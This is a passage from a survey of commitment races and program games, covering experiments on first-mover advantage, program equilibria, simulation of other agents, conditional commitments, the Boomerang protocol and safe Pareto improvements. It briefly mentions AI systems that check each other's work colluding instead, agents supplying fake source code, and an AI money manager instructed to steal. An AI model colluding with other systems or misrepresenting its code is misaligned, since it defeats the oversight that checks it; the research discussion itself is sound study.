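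Mixed strategies cannot always preserve the leader's advantage. In quantity competition, where firms can choose any output, the leader has a single best quantity and no reason to randomise. Morgan and Várdy later showed, in *The Fragility of Commitment*, that if the follower must then pay a small cost to see the leader's action, the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not see it. In the earlier example, the leader's profit would fall from 18 to 16 and the follower's would rise from 9 to 16. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are only boundedly rational, for instance if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

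Suppose instead that the follower in Bagwell's example cannot choose whether to look, and chance determines whether it sees the leader's move. If it sees the move more than half the time, the leader does best to expand. A follower who sees nothing can work this out and yield too, so the leader gets the full 5. Below one half, the leader gets 4. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use slightly different payoffs, under which the leader gets no advantage if the chance of being seen is two-thirds or less, and the full advantage if it is three-quarters or more.

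### What people do

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using payoffs with the same structure as his. A leader who expanded earned 4.80 marks if the follower yielded and 1.60 if it held. A leader who held earned 6.40 if the follower yielded and 3.20 if it held. Students drew numbered chips from an urn to add noise to the signal, which the experimenters wrote on a sealed envelope containing the leader's true choice. The follower had to respond before opening it.

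Forty students, half of them leaders, played each of three versions for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. Huck and Müller then ran ten rounds of the noisiest version with another 22 students.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who expanded in the first round | Leaders who expanded in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
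| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders held. As leaders gained experience, more of them expanded, contrary to the prediction. Leaders expanded most consistently with 1% noise, even more than with no noise. Only 3 of the 23 decisions to hold in the noiseless version could be explained by a follower's earlier refusal to yield, so Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders there were bored and wanted a change.

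The followers responded to the signal, although Bagwell's equilibrium requires them to ignore it. In the noisy versions, they held after an "expand" signal in 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%. Without noise, they held slightly more often after seeing the leader expand, in 10.4% of cases. Leaders learned that followers took signals at face value. With 10% noise and followers who always did so, a leader would earn 4.48 marks on average by expanding and 3.52 by holding.

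Trusting the signal was also sensible. In the ten-round session, leaders expanded 71% of the time, so a "hold" signal was right almost four times in five. This fits Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument that real uncertainty about the leader gives the follower a reason to look. It is harder to tell whether the students were playing van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were consistent with it, but those rounds had too few "hold" signals to test the followers' choices properly.

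The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four versions of the game and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise later experiments with similar results. Müller again found that low noise did not remove the advantage. Morgan and Várdy found that the advantage survived when the cost of looking was low but not when it was high. Güth, Müller and Spiegel varied the chance that the follower saw the leader's move, and leaders did at least as well when that chance was higher. People therefore behave much more as Schelling expected than as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, though these are simple games played for small sums.

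### The blindfold

If a commitment works only when the other side sees it, the other side might protect itself by refusing to look. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay about commitment races proposed that a driver in Chicken wear a blindfold. The other driver then has no reason to throw out the steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to.

The payoffs partly support this. If a blindfolded driver goes straight a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the other driver gains nothing by committing, and loses by it if the blindfolded driver goes straight slightly more often. A driver who would otherwise have yielded for a payoff of 1 can hope for about 2.5 by putting on the blindfold.

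But if the other driver has thrown out its wheel anyway, the blindfolded driver crashes a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.5. The driver gains 1.5 when the blindfold deters a commitment and loses 1.5 when it doesn't, so the blindfold is worth wearing only if it deters more than half of the opponents who would otherwise commit. The opponent also has to know about the blindfold, or it will throw out its wheel as before.

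The commenter suggested improving the blindfold by adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other driver has swerved. If both drivers had one, they would be back in the original game with no reason to remove their steering wheels. Kokotajlo objected that a driver with a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold, because only the driver with the scanner can still adapt. The commenter replied that giving up the scanner helps only if the opponent knows about it, so the advantage again depends on communication.

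The discussion then turned to agents that never meet and learn about each other only through simulation. The commenter thought either side could cut off communication by declining to simulate the other. Kokotajlo answered that this stops communication in only one direction, since others may still be able to simulate the agent that declined and learn what it has committed to. Refusing to simulate others is therefore itself a commitment to act on one's prior beliefs, in the hope that others will notice and adapt.

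This seems right, and it means the drivers would still race to commit, now by trying to be the first to put on a blindfold. A blindfolded driver who is known to always go straight has the same power over a sighted opponent as a driver with no steering wheel. If both drivers put on blindfolds, each expecting the other to keep looking and give way, they crash.

A blindfolded driver can also infer a commitment it can't see. If it knows the payoffs and knows that its opponent is quick and ruthless, it may conclude that the opponent has probably got rid of its steering wheel. Kokotajlo made a similar point about agents that try to plan exceptions to their own commitments. While thinking about which exceptions to allow, such an agent might accidentally realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and then give in. He suggested that an AI could put off thinking about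 what hostile agents might commit to until it understood bargaining better. That might help, but the agent would need to know which thoughts to avoid before having them, and this probably gets harder as it gets better at drawing conclusions from little evidence.

An agent has reason to avoid learning of the other side's commitment if it knows that it would yield once it looked. An agent that can learn of the commitment and still keep to its own policy, as Yudkowsky expects of updateless agents, doesn't need to avoid looking.

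### Better detection and better concealment

In Chicken and in Bagwell's example, a follower's ability to detect commitments mainly benefits the leader. In Bagwell's example, as the signal's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, the leader's gain over simultaneous play rises from 0.5 to 1 in the equilibrium that favours the leader. The follower, like the predictor in Chicken, would be better off if everyone knew that it couldn't detect commitments.

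But a leader can do worse when the follower sees a little of its action than when the follower sees nothing. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies leaders who can commit only to a range of actions, and shows that the results also apply when the follower learns only which range the leader's action falls in. In one of the paper's examples, two firms choose quantities, and the leader's profit is 0.40 if the follower sees its exact output and about 0.12 if the follower sees nothing. If the follower learns only whether the leader's output is between 1/8 and 1/3, the leader gets only 0.08 in one equilibrium. The leader stays inside that range because, if it didn't, the follower would assume its output was very low and produce more itself.

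Commitments to probabilities are especially hard to show because a follower usually sees only a record of past actions. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, proved that in most games that aren't zero-sum, the ideal mixed commitment fails if the follower is even slightly uncertain about the leader's probabilities. In Bagwell's example, as in the Up–Down game, the leader's best commitment is to randomise at almost even odds, which yields almost 5.5. But if the follower judges by 100 past moves, a leader that expands at even odds will seem to expand too rarely 46% of the time and will average about 4.6. A leader that expands 60% of the time will rarely be misjudged and will average about 5.4. Muthukumar and Sahai showed that adjusted commitments like this approach the ideal payoff as the record grows, and that a leader can gain very little by misleading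 the follower.

Refusing unfair demands with a set probability has the same weakness, since an opponent who has seen only a few refusals could easily misjudge the odds and make the demand anyway. A refuser with a short record therefore needs to refuse more often than would be enough to deter an opponent who knew the odds.

Concealment can help an agent whose commitment others would exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Chicken, hiding a real commitment wastes it, but faking one could help. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay imagined an agent that throws out its steering wheel while relying on a friend to jump in with a replacement. If such tricks become common, a driver who sees a wheel fly out may decide to call the bluff by going straight. Suppose a faker would then swerve at the last moment. Calling the bluff is the same gamble as committing against a driver who may or may not give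 way, so it is worthwhile only when more than 60% of the drivers who throw out a wheel are fakers. If the payoff from a crash is −500 instead of −5, the threshold rises to 99.2%. So the worse a crash would be, the more fakers there can be before drivers stop giving way to a display of commitment, unless they can inspect the other driver's whole decision procedure and find out about the friend.

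## Does being first still matter when agents can read each other's programs?

In a game of chicken, a driver who could inspect the other's whole decision procedure would know whether throwing a steering wheel out of the window was a bluff. Nobody can inspect a human driver that thoroughly, but one computer program can read another. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. The players submit at the same time, so neither has seen the other's program when choosing their own.

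### Programs that recognise each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. In the ordinary one-shot game, mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium.

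The same trick works in Chicken with a program that swerves if the other program is identical to it and otherwise goes straight. If both drivers submit it, each gets 3. A driver who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other car goes straight. A program that always goes straight gets −5, so committing to go straight, as a driver would by throwing out the steering wheel, achieves nothing here.

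Tennenholtz also proved that programs can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, including at random. The only condition is that each player gets at least its security level, or guaranteed minimum. In Chicken, that minimum is 1, because the worst one driver can do to the other is go straight, and the other can then swerve for 1. A driver who yields to a committed opponent also gets 1.

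In each row of the table below, both drivers submit a program that does what the row describes if the two programs match and goes straight if they don't.

| If the programs match | First driver's payoff | Second driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3 | 3 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5 | 1 |
| First goes straight half the time, second swerves | 4 | 2 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1 | 5 |
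| Each goes straight half the time, independently | 1 | 1 |

Every row is an equilibrium, because a driver who submits a different program gets at most 1. That includes the last row, where the drivers crash a quarter of the time and each does worse than the 2.5 they would expect without programs.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the idea from programs to commitment devices in general, such as lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. A folk theorem shows that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. The best-known folk theorems concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely, but in this paper's setting the players meet only once.

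Commitment devices that respond to each other can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoided this by making each device respond to the other side's device rather than to the action it produces. A shop's advertisement must then determine a price for every advertisement the rival might place. Their devices are also voluntary, meaning that a player can choose an action without using one, and the other side's device cannot react to that choice.

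They also covered outcomes that Tennenholtz's result leaves out because players can reach them only by randomising together. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if neither does. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Players who randomise independently can get at most 3.125 each, but a fair lottery over who fights would give them 5 each. Kalai and colleagues had each device include a number between 0 and 1, and used the fractional part of the sum to decide the lottery. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the result. The drivers in Chicken can divide the full 6 points in any proportion that leaves each at least 1 without a joint lottery, since one of them can always swerve while the other varies how often it goes straight.

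### Nothing selects the program

The rules of a program game make neither player the leader, but they don't determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach, and the drivers in Chicken want different ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compared the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale happens only if both sign the same one. They thought the two were unlikely to do so without communicating, but fairly likely to if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding.

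Mismatched programs do more harm in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one driver submits the program that would give each driver 3, and the other submits the program that would give the second driver 5. The texts differ, so both programs go straight and the cars crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, mismatched programs defect, which is what the players would have done without them.

In some games, the process of committing can determine the outcome. Dutta and Ishii (2014), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, studied players who can rule out some of their future actions over several periods before choosing from the rest. This leads to a unique and efficient outcome in pure coordination games and in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but either can play safe alone. Both players prefer the same equilibrium in those games, so neither gains by getting its own way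 first.

In Chicken, a driver can gain by fixing its program early. If one driver publishes a program that it can no longer change, the other can read it before writing its own. The first driver therefore publishes a program that always goes straight, the second submits one that swerves, and they get 5 and 1. Committing first is worth 4 more than committing second, just as it was with steering wheels. The gain over submitting at the same time depends on which equilibrium the drivers would have reached. It is 2 if both would have swerved, and zero if the first would have gone straight and the second swerved anyway.

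This works only if the second driver can be sure that the published program is the one that will run. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* mentions that an agent might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

### Commitments about commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses what happens when agents fix their programs one after another. It defines an absolute commitment as one that is irrevocable and can depend on other agents' commitments. The main application is smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain outside their creators' control and usually have public code.

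They illustrated the idea with the letters that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, which state what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose each side's spies know the other's orders with certainty, and an enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister then has no good option, because ordering retaliation brings on an attack and forbidding it leaves Britain exposed. But if Britain commits first, it can announce that it will forbid retaliation if its enemies do the same and attack them pre-emptively if they don't, and the enemies then comply.

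The ability to respond to commitments therefore doesn't protect the second agent, because the first agent's commitment can already include a penalty for the commitment the second would like to make. This ability can even increase the leader's gain. In the earlier example of quantity competition, a leader that simply commits to an output earns 18, compared with 16 if both firms choose at once. Suppose the leader instead commits to producing 6 if its rival commits to producing next to nothing, and 12 otherwise, which would drive the price to zero. The rival's best response is to produce next to nothing and accept a tiny profit, and the leader earns almost 36. The advantage of leading over choosing at the same time rises from 2 to almost 20. Chicken has no such increase, because the leader already gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.

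Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if such commitments leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the agents commit in. A game is resilient if all the agents have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway. In one of their examples of a game that isn't resilient, one agent can hand over a coin, and a second agent can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitment, the second agent's threat to do so if it doesn't get the coin isn't credible, so the first agent keeps the coin, but if the second agent can commit to the threat, the first hands the coin over.

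The difference can be hard to spot. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. The schemes do the same job, but only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and so to lose a deposit. They showed that checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general, though an efficient method exists for two players who can see all of each other's moves. They also found that once an agent has a profitable attack of this kind, giving one more agent the power to commit last cannot undermine it.

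The players in the commitment folk theorem can make equally responsive commitments, but they choose them simultaneously. A driver who submits a program that punishes any program that isn't a copy of itself has to guess what the other driver will submit, and they crash if the guess is wrong. Under Landis and Schwartzbach's rules, a driver who commits first doesn't have to guess, because the other driver reads the commitment before choosing. Responsive commitments can therefore remove the leader's advantage when players commit simultaneously, but not when one commits first.

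### Choosing a program without knowing the other's

DiGiovanni objected to Yudkowsky that the problem in a commitment race is precisely that agents must choose their programs without common knowledge about each other. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that hopes for mutual cooperation might meet a program that insists on a biased coin toss, with odds that leave the agent barely better off than it would be under mutual defection.

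*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) develops the point formally. Unlike most work on program games, it doesn't assume that the players have reached an equilibrium. It assumes only that each player submits the best program given its beliefs about what the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Their example concerns two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, but it carries over to Chicken. Imagine a program that goes straight against everything except a program that always goes straight, to which it yields. It looks attractive because it gets 5 from anyone who swerves and avoids a crash with the most stubborn opponent. But a driver who expects to meet it should submit the stubborn program. As for any driver who commits without knowing whether the other will give way, this is better than swerving if the chance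 of meeting the yielding program, and not another stubborn one, is above 60%. (Submitting the yielding program is worse than swerving, because two copies of it crash into each other.)

If both drivers think this way, both submit the stubborn program and crash. Each program can read the other in full, but a program that always goes straight ignores what it reads. The ability to read doesn't help here because the drivers have to predict each other before their programs read anything.

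DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which programs renegotiate. Each program has a default way of playing. When two such programs meet, they work out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, assistants that would have insisted on different times could settle on a third time that is neither's first choice.

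A player might fear that being willing to renegotiate would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that a player prefers some form of renegotiation if it is certain that others won't punish it for this willingness. Under similar assumptions, players do at least as well as they otherwise would by submitting programs that guarantee them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome.

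In Chicken, that lowest payoff is 1, which a driver gets for yielding. The guarantee would replace the crash with a much better outcome, but the drivers would still compete over everything between 1 and 5. It could even encourage stubbornness, because a driver who expects a clash to end with both getting 1 loses nothing by demanding 5 instead of yielding, however unlikely the other is to give way.

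### Programs that reason about each other

Comparing source code is a crude way for a program to recognise an opponent that behaves the same way, since two programs that behave identically may differ by a comma. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to the other program's behaviour rather than its text.

One approach uses mathematical proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe DupocBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that defects unless it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues had earlier shown that two copies find this proof if the permitted length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. A similar program for Chicken would swerve only if it found a proof that the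 other driver will swerve. Two copies would each get 3, but either would crash into a driver who always goes straight.

A program can also simulate the other program and copy what it does. If both do this, the simulations never end, so each program must have a small chance of cooperating immediately instead of simulating. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), more elaborate programs of this type can support a much wider range of equilibria than the simplest version, but they cannot support every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem unless both programs share random numbers.

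In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and that defecting can no longer influence anyone. So in the main model the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on, with a small chance, perhaps 1%, of stopping at each level. Any agent is then probably simulated, in which case the agents above it would see it defect.

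Kovarik and colleagues proved that this set-up is equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely, which makes both cooperation and extortion possible. For example, an agent could cheat the other whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10, cooperate the rest of the time, and defect permanently if the other doesn't accept this. Better ways of reading programs reduce the need for identical texts, but the agents still have to settle on one of many equilibria, some of them very unequal.

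### When reading has a price

Examining another agent usually takes effort, so an agent may choose not to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* models this with a game in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn what the other will do, and then plays its best response. The other player cannot tell whether it has been simulated.

In the main example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000 equally, but Bobble could have instructed it to steal the full $150,000. Alice expects this and walks away. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system. In one equilibrium, the system steals 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she gains $16,250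 and Bobble gains $25,000. (The equilibrium in which she walks away without simulating also remains.)

Alice does not simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. At half the price, she would still simulate five times in six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by changing its instructions. But the system would steal only 3.5% of the time. Cheap simulation can help both sides in this way in nearly any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player cannot trust the other.

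In Chicken, the obstacle is a conflict over who yields. If the simulator gets a reward for simulating, it always does so, and the other driver becomes the leader and gets 5. The simulator is then in the same position as the known predictor, which got only 1. But if simulating lowers its payoff, the simulator may leave the other program unread. Then there is still an equilibrium in which the simulator always goes straight and the other driver always swerves, because simulating would only confirm what the simulator already expects.

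In another equilibrium, the simulator looks only some of the time. Suppose looking subtracts 0.3 from its payoff. The simulator looks 60% of the time and otherwise goes straight without looking, while the other driver goes straight 5% of the time. Going straight earns the other driver 5 if the simulator looks and −5 if it doesn't, which averages 1, the same as swerving. The simulator averages 4.5. As the penalty for looking rises, the simulator's average payoff falls, reaching 2.5 at a penalty of 1.5.

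A small penalty for simulating doesn't guarantee the simulator a better result, because the equilibrium in which it yields and gets a payoff of 1 also survives. But the example shows that an agent able to read others' programs need not follow the other agents. It is certain to follow only if they are sure it will read their programs.

The effects in other games vary widely. Like other kinds of prediction, simulation never hurts the simulator in zero-sum games, but it can hurt both players when cooperation depends on privacy. In one example from the same paper, two founders can build a business worth 100 to each, and one of them then protects their savings with a four-letter password. If the other founder could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the founder who would set the password refuses to go into business.

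*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose randomness nobody else can predict. Simulating such an agent reveals the odds of each action but not the action itself. This keeps a randomly chosen password secret, but it can undo the benefit of simulation in games of trust.

In their version, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 to earn a $40,000 profit, which they would share. If Bob submits a robot that always cooperates, Alice would still lend to one that cooperates 99% of the time. Because she can learn the rate by simulating the robot, Bob in effect commits first, and he can keep lowering the rate until it reaches about 83%, where lending earns her nothing on average. But then she can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she won't lend.

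The outcome improves if Alice can also choose to trust the robot partially, which gives her less to gain and less to lose. She would switch from full to partial trust if the robot's cooperation rate fell below about 88%, so Bob doesn't lower it further, and both can make a profit. Kovařík and colleagues also proved that this kind of simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players in games where the simulated player sees the simulator's action before responding.

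### Does transparency ease the race?

In his 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton asked when mutual transparency eases commitment races and when it makes them worse. In the game of Chicken, the answer depends largely on when agents can start reading each other's programs. If they can do so while still choosing their own, each has a reason to finish first, and greater transparency makes the race worse because the other side is sure to see the finished program. If neither can read anything until both programs are final, an agent gains nothing by finishing early, though it may still submit a program that refuses to yield, in the hope that the other's will.

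Duclaux and colleagues tested how transparency affects cooperation in simulated populations of programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which may identify the opponent exactly, narrow the possibilities or reveal nothing. This covers cases such as an AI system that others can question but whose internal workings they cannot see. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged as successful programs replaced others. Duclaux and colleagues saw this as a concern because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead.

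*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

The finding about cooperation, like the laboratory results on fast responses, does not transfer easily to Chicken, because a program that recognises a stubborn opponent still does best to swerve. Programs that yield may therefore spread when many opponents are stubborn, and stubborn programs do better as yielding ones become more common.

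## Can conditional or delayed commitments remove the advantage of being first?

An agent that submits a stubborn program fixes its behaviour before it knows whom it will meet. It might do better to commit early but leave open the choices that depend on what it doesn't know yet.

In the earlier case where one driver in ten has jammed steering, committing at once was worth 4, and waiting to find out was worth up to 4.6 if no rival committed first. A driver could instead commit at once to going straight unless the other car's steering turns out to be jammed. The driver then gets 5 against nine rivals in ten and 1 against the tenth, an average of 4.6, and no rival can commit first while the driver investigates.

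But a rival that knows about the exception can jam its own steering on purpose. If a fraction *f* of the rivals with working steering do this, the average falls to 4.6 − 3.6*f*, so the exception is worth including only if *f* is below 1/6. This is the same formula as the one for waiting, except that *f*, the chance that a rival exploits the exception, replaces the chance that it commits first.

### Committing to a procedure

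In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay about commitment races, Jesse Clifton suggested that agents commit to a procedure for bargaining with future partners. An agent and its partner would agree on a model of the world, using what both know by then, and then apply a bargaining rule to it, such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The agent can keep learning after it commits, because what it learns goes into the model. Two drivers committed to this procedure would settle on payoffs of 3 each if both cars worked, but if one car's steering had jammed, the other driver would swerve.

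Clifton acknowledged that the agents still have to choose which bargaining rules they will accept, and the two he named can divide the same $10 differently. The agents also need a way to agree on the model, and there may be good ways that one of them has never thought of. He suggested a "deliberation module", a part of the agent that would consider a partner's reasons for using another procedure and could be persuaded by them. Kokotajlo liked this idea, but said the module would have to reason about general principles. If it reasoned about which answer would bring the best results, it would become a bully or a coward itself.

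His broader reply was that conditional commitments are still commitments, and somebody has to choose the conditions. This is hard. An agent may take a very long time to think of all the right exceptions, and the thinking can itself lead it to give in to opponents it expects to threaten it. He found Clifton's procedure reasonable on its face, but several commitments that had once looked good had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

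Procedures also take time to run, and the other side may refuse to wait. Another commenter imagined an AI car buyer that calls off the deal if the seller spends more than ten steps of computation on its answer. The seller could then use only answers it had worked out beforehand. Human salespeople do much the same with offers that expire when the customer leaves the shop.

The procedure requires both agents to adopt it and to be able to compare and check each other's models of the world. An agent that adopts it alone and meets a driver with no steering wheel still has to choose between payoffs of 1 and −5.

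### Revising a commitment from the starting point

An updateless agent can adopt a more flexible kind of commitment by itself. Ordinary updatelessness works badly if the agent's starting beliefs left something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with possibilities the agent has never conceived of, such as a rule that a board-game player discovers mid-game, rather than those it is merely unsure about.

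The post's example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves before she does. With the payoffs used here, a policy of going straight whatever she sees earns her 5, because the predictor foresees it and swerves. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight earns her 1, so she commits to going straight. She hasn't thought of "crazy" predictors, who go straight whatever she does, when she sees the other car coming straight at her.

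If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery, keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *c* she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had she thought of them. Going straight would have been worth 5 − 10*c* on average and yielding 1, so she yields if *c* is above 40%.

But she still judges her policy from the starting point. Suppose she concludes that *c* should have been 10%. The driver in front of her must be crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved, but she goes straight anyway and crashes because the policy was worth 4 on average at the start. Open-mindedness lets her add possibilities and revise her starting probabilities, but not act on evidence about the particular opponent she has met. It also doesn't let her undo past actions, so it wouldn't help a driver who had physically thrown out the steering wheel.

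Opponents can also exploit open-mindedness. If Alice would put *c* at 50%, a normal predictor can go straight just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve and get 1 instead of 5. The post shows that no policy can always be both the best from the starting point and safe from this kind of manipulation, and it favors giving up safety from manipulation.

Kokotajlo argued in the comments that this brings the commitment race back, because if acting crazy makes others revise their starting beliefs, agents will race to act crazy. A defender of the approach replied that opponents can gain only by telling Alice about possibilities she would have wanted to know about from the start, so she does no worse than if she had known about them all along. That seems right, but an agent that knows everything from the start can still lose a commitment race.

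Letting agents repair hasty commitments later makes early commitments wiser, but it also gives agents less reason to delay them. Under the earlier made-up formula, in which an agent expects 5 − 8/*n* after *n* hours of thought, an agent that could fully repair its commitment later could commit immediately and still expect 5, and so could its rival.

An agent can adopt open-minded updatelessness on its own, but it needs good judgement about what it should have believed. To benefit in Chicken, it must also be predictable. According to the post, other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment, so an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded.

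### The Boomerang protocol

In *Boomerang*, agents publish their commitments through a shared system that establishes when each one arrived, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period and then becomes binding.

Before the freeze, each agent submits a hash (a scrambled version) of its final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The hash fixes the decision without revealing it, and the agent reveals the decision after the freeze. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment freezes later than the other's. In the post's example, the tentative period lasts one minute.

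| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't seen hers in time, publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice keeps hers |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision to keep hers |
| 1:01 | Alice's commitment freezes |
| 1:02 | Bob's commitment freezes |
| 1:07 | With both decisions revealed, Alice's commitment binds her and Bob's lapses |

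If they had thrown out real steering wheels, they would have crashed. Here Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 1, so going first is still worth 4 more than going second, but the crossed commitments don't cause a crash. If each driver is equally likely to publish first, both expect 3, the same as if they had tossed a coin. If one is always faster, that driver always gets 5.

Bob can't frighten Alice into withdrawing by submitting an unconditional decision to go straight, because she can't see his decision before hers is final. If she withdraws, he gets 5 whether or not his decision is conditional, and if she doesn't, the unconditional decision gets him −5 instead of 1. He can't show it to her early either, because anyone who learns a decision before the freeze can cancel the commitment.

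A reputation for ruthlessness could still make an opponent withdraw, even when a single decision to go straight cannot. If Alice thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to go straight regardless of what she does, she does better by withdrawing. The author considers making all agents anonymous to prevent such reputations, but this would also erase good ones. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents would make every new identity look suspicious.

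The protocol is meant to start with a single race to publish first, then give everyone time to think. Several of its details are meant to prevent later races. If agents could end the tentative period early, they would race to end it. Submitting a final decision quickly would hint that an agent did not intend to withdraw, so the author suggests accepting final decisions only after some time has passed.

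An optional rule lets the agents bargain during the delay. In the post's version of Chicken, Alice would get 10 and Bob −20 if he swerved into the shrubbery. Bob instead suggests that they both stop, and offers to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1, which would give her 11 and him −1. The rule lets Alice withdraw her commitment on the condition that he later makes this promise, so she can accept without risking her lead. But she could also hold out for a better offer until just before her deadline, and the deal might fail because Bob runs out of time. The author proposes a cut-off after which nobody can make new offers.

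A commenter objected that a first mover who wants to keep its advantage would make an irrevocable commitment outside the system. One reply was that the first mover loses nothing under the protocol, because its commitment freezes before its rival's. That answers the objection for an agent that is sure of being first. An agent that expects to be slower has more reason to commit outside the system, since an irrevocable commitment there would bind it before its faster rival's commitment froze. The author accepted that committing elsewhere may be too easy and that preventing it would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". Agents could penalise outside commitments, but each would prefer that the others do it.

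Boomerang therefore requires both sides to use the same trusted record and to have no easy alternative. Each side must also learn of the other's commitment before the freeze, though not instantly.

### Making a clash less harmful

Agents who cannot agree on who should yield might still agree to make their clashes less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagined two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 1.

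The countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives face the same choices and scores as before, so they should bargain the same way. But if both make demands, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that sent its army against an unarmed neighbour would get 5 and leave the neighbour with −5.

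Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves every party at least as well off as the original game would have, however the representatives would have played it, so the countries don't have to agree on a fair division or predict who would have won. DiGiovanni describes another version in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems. Agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda cites single combat as a historical precedent.

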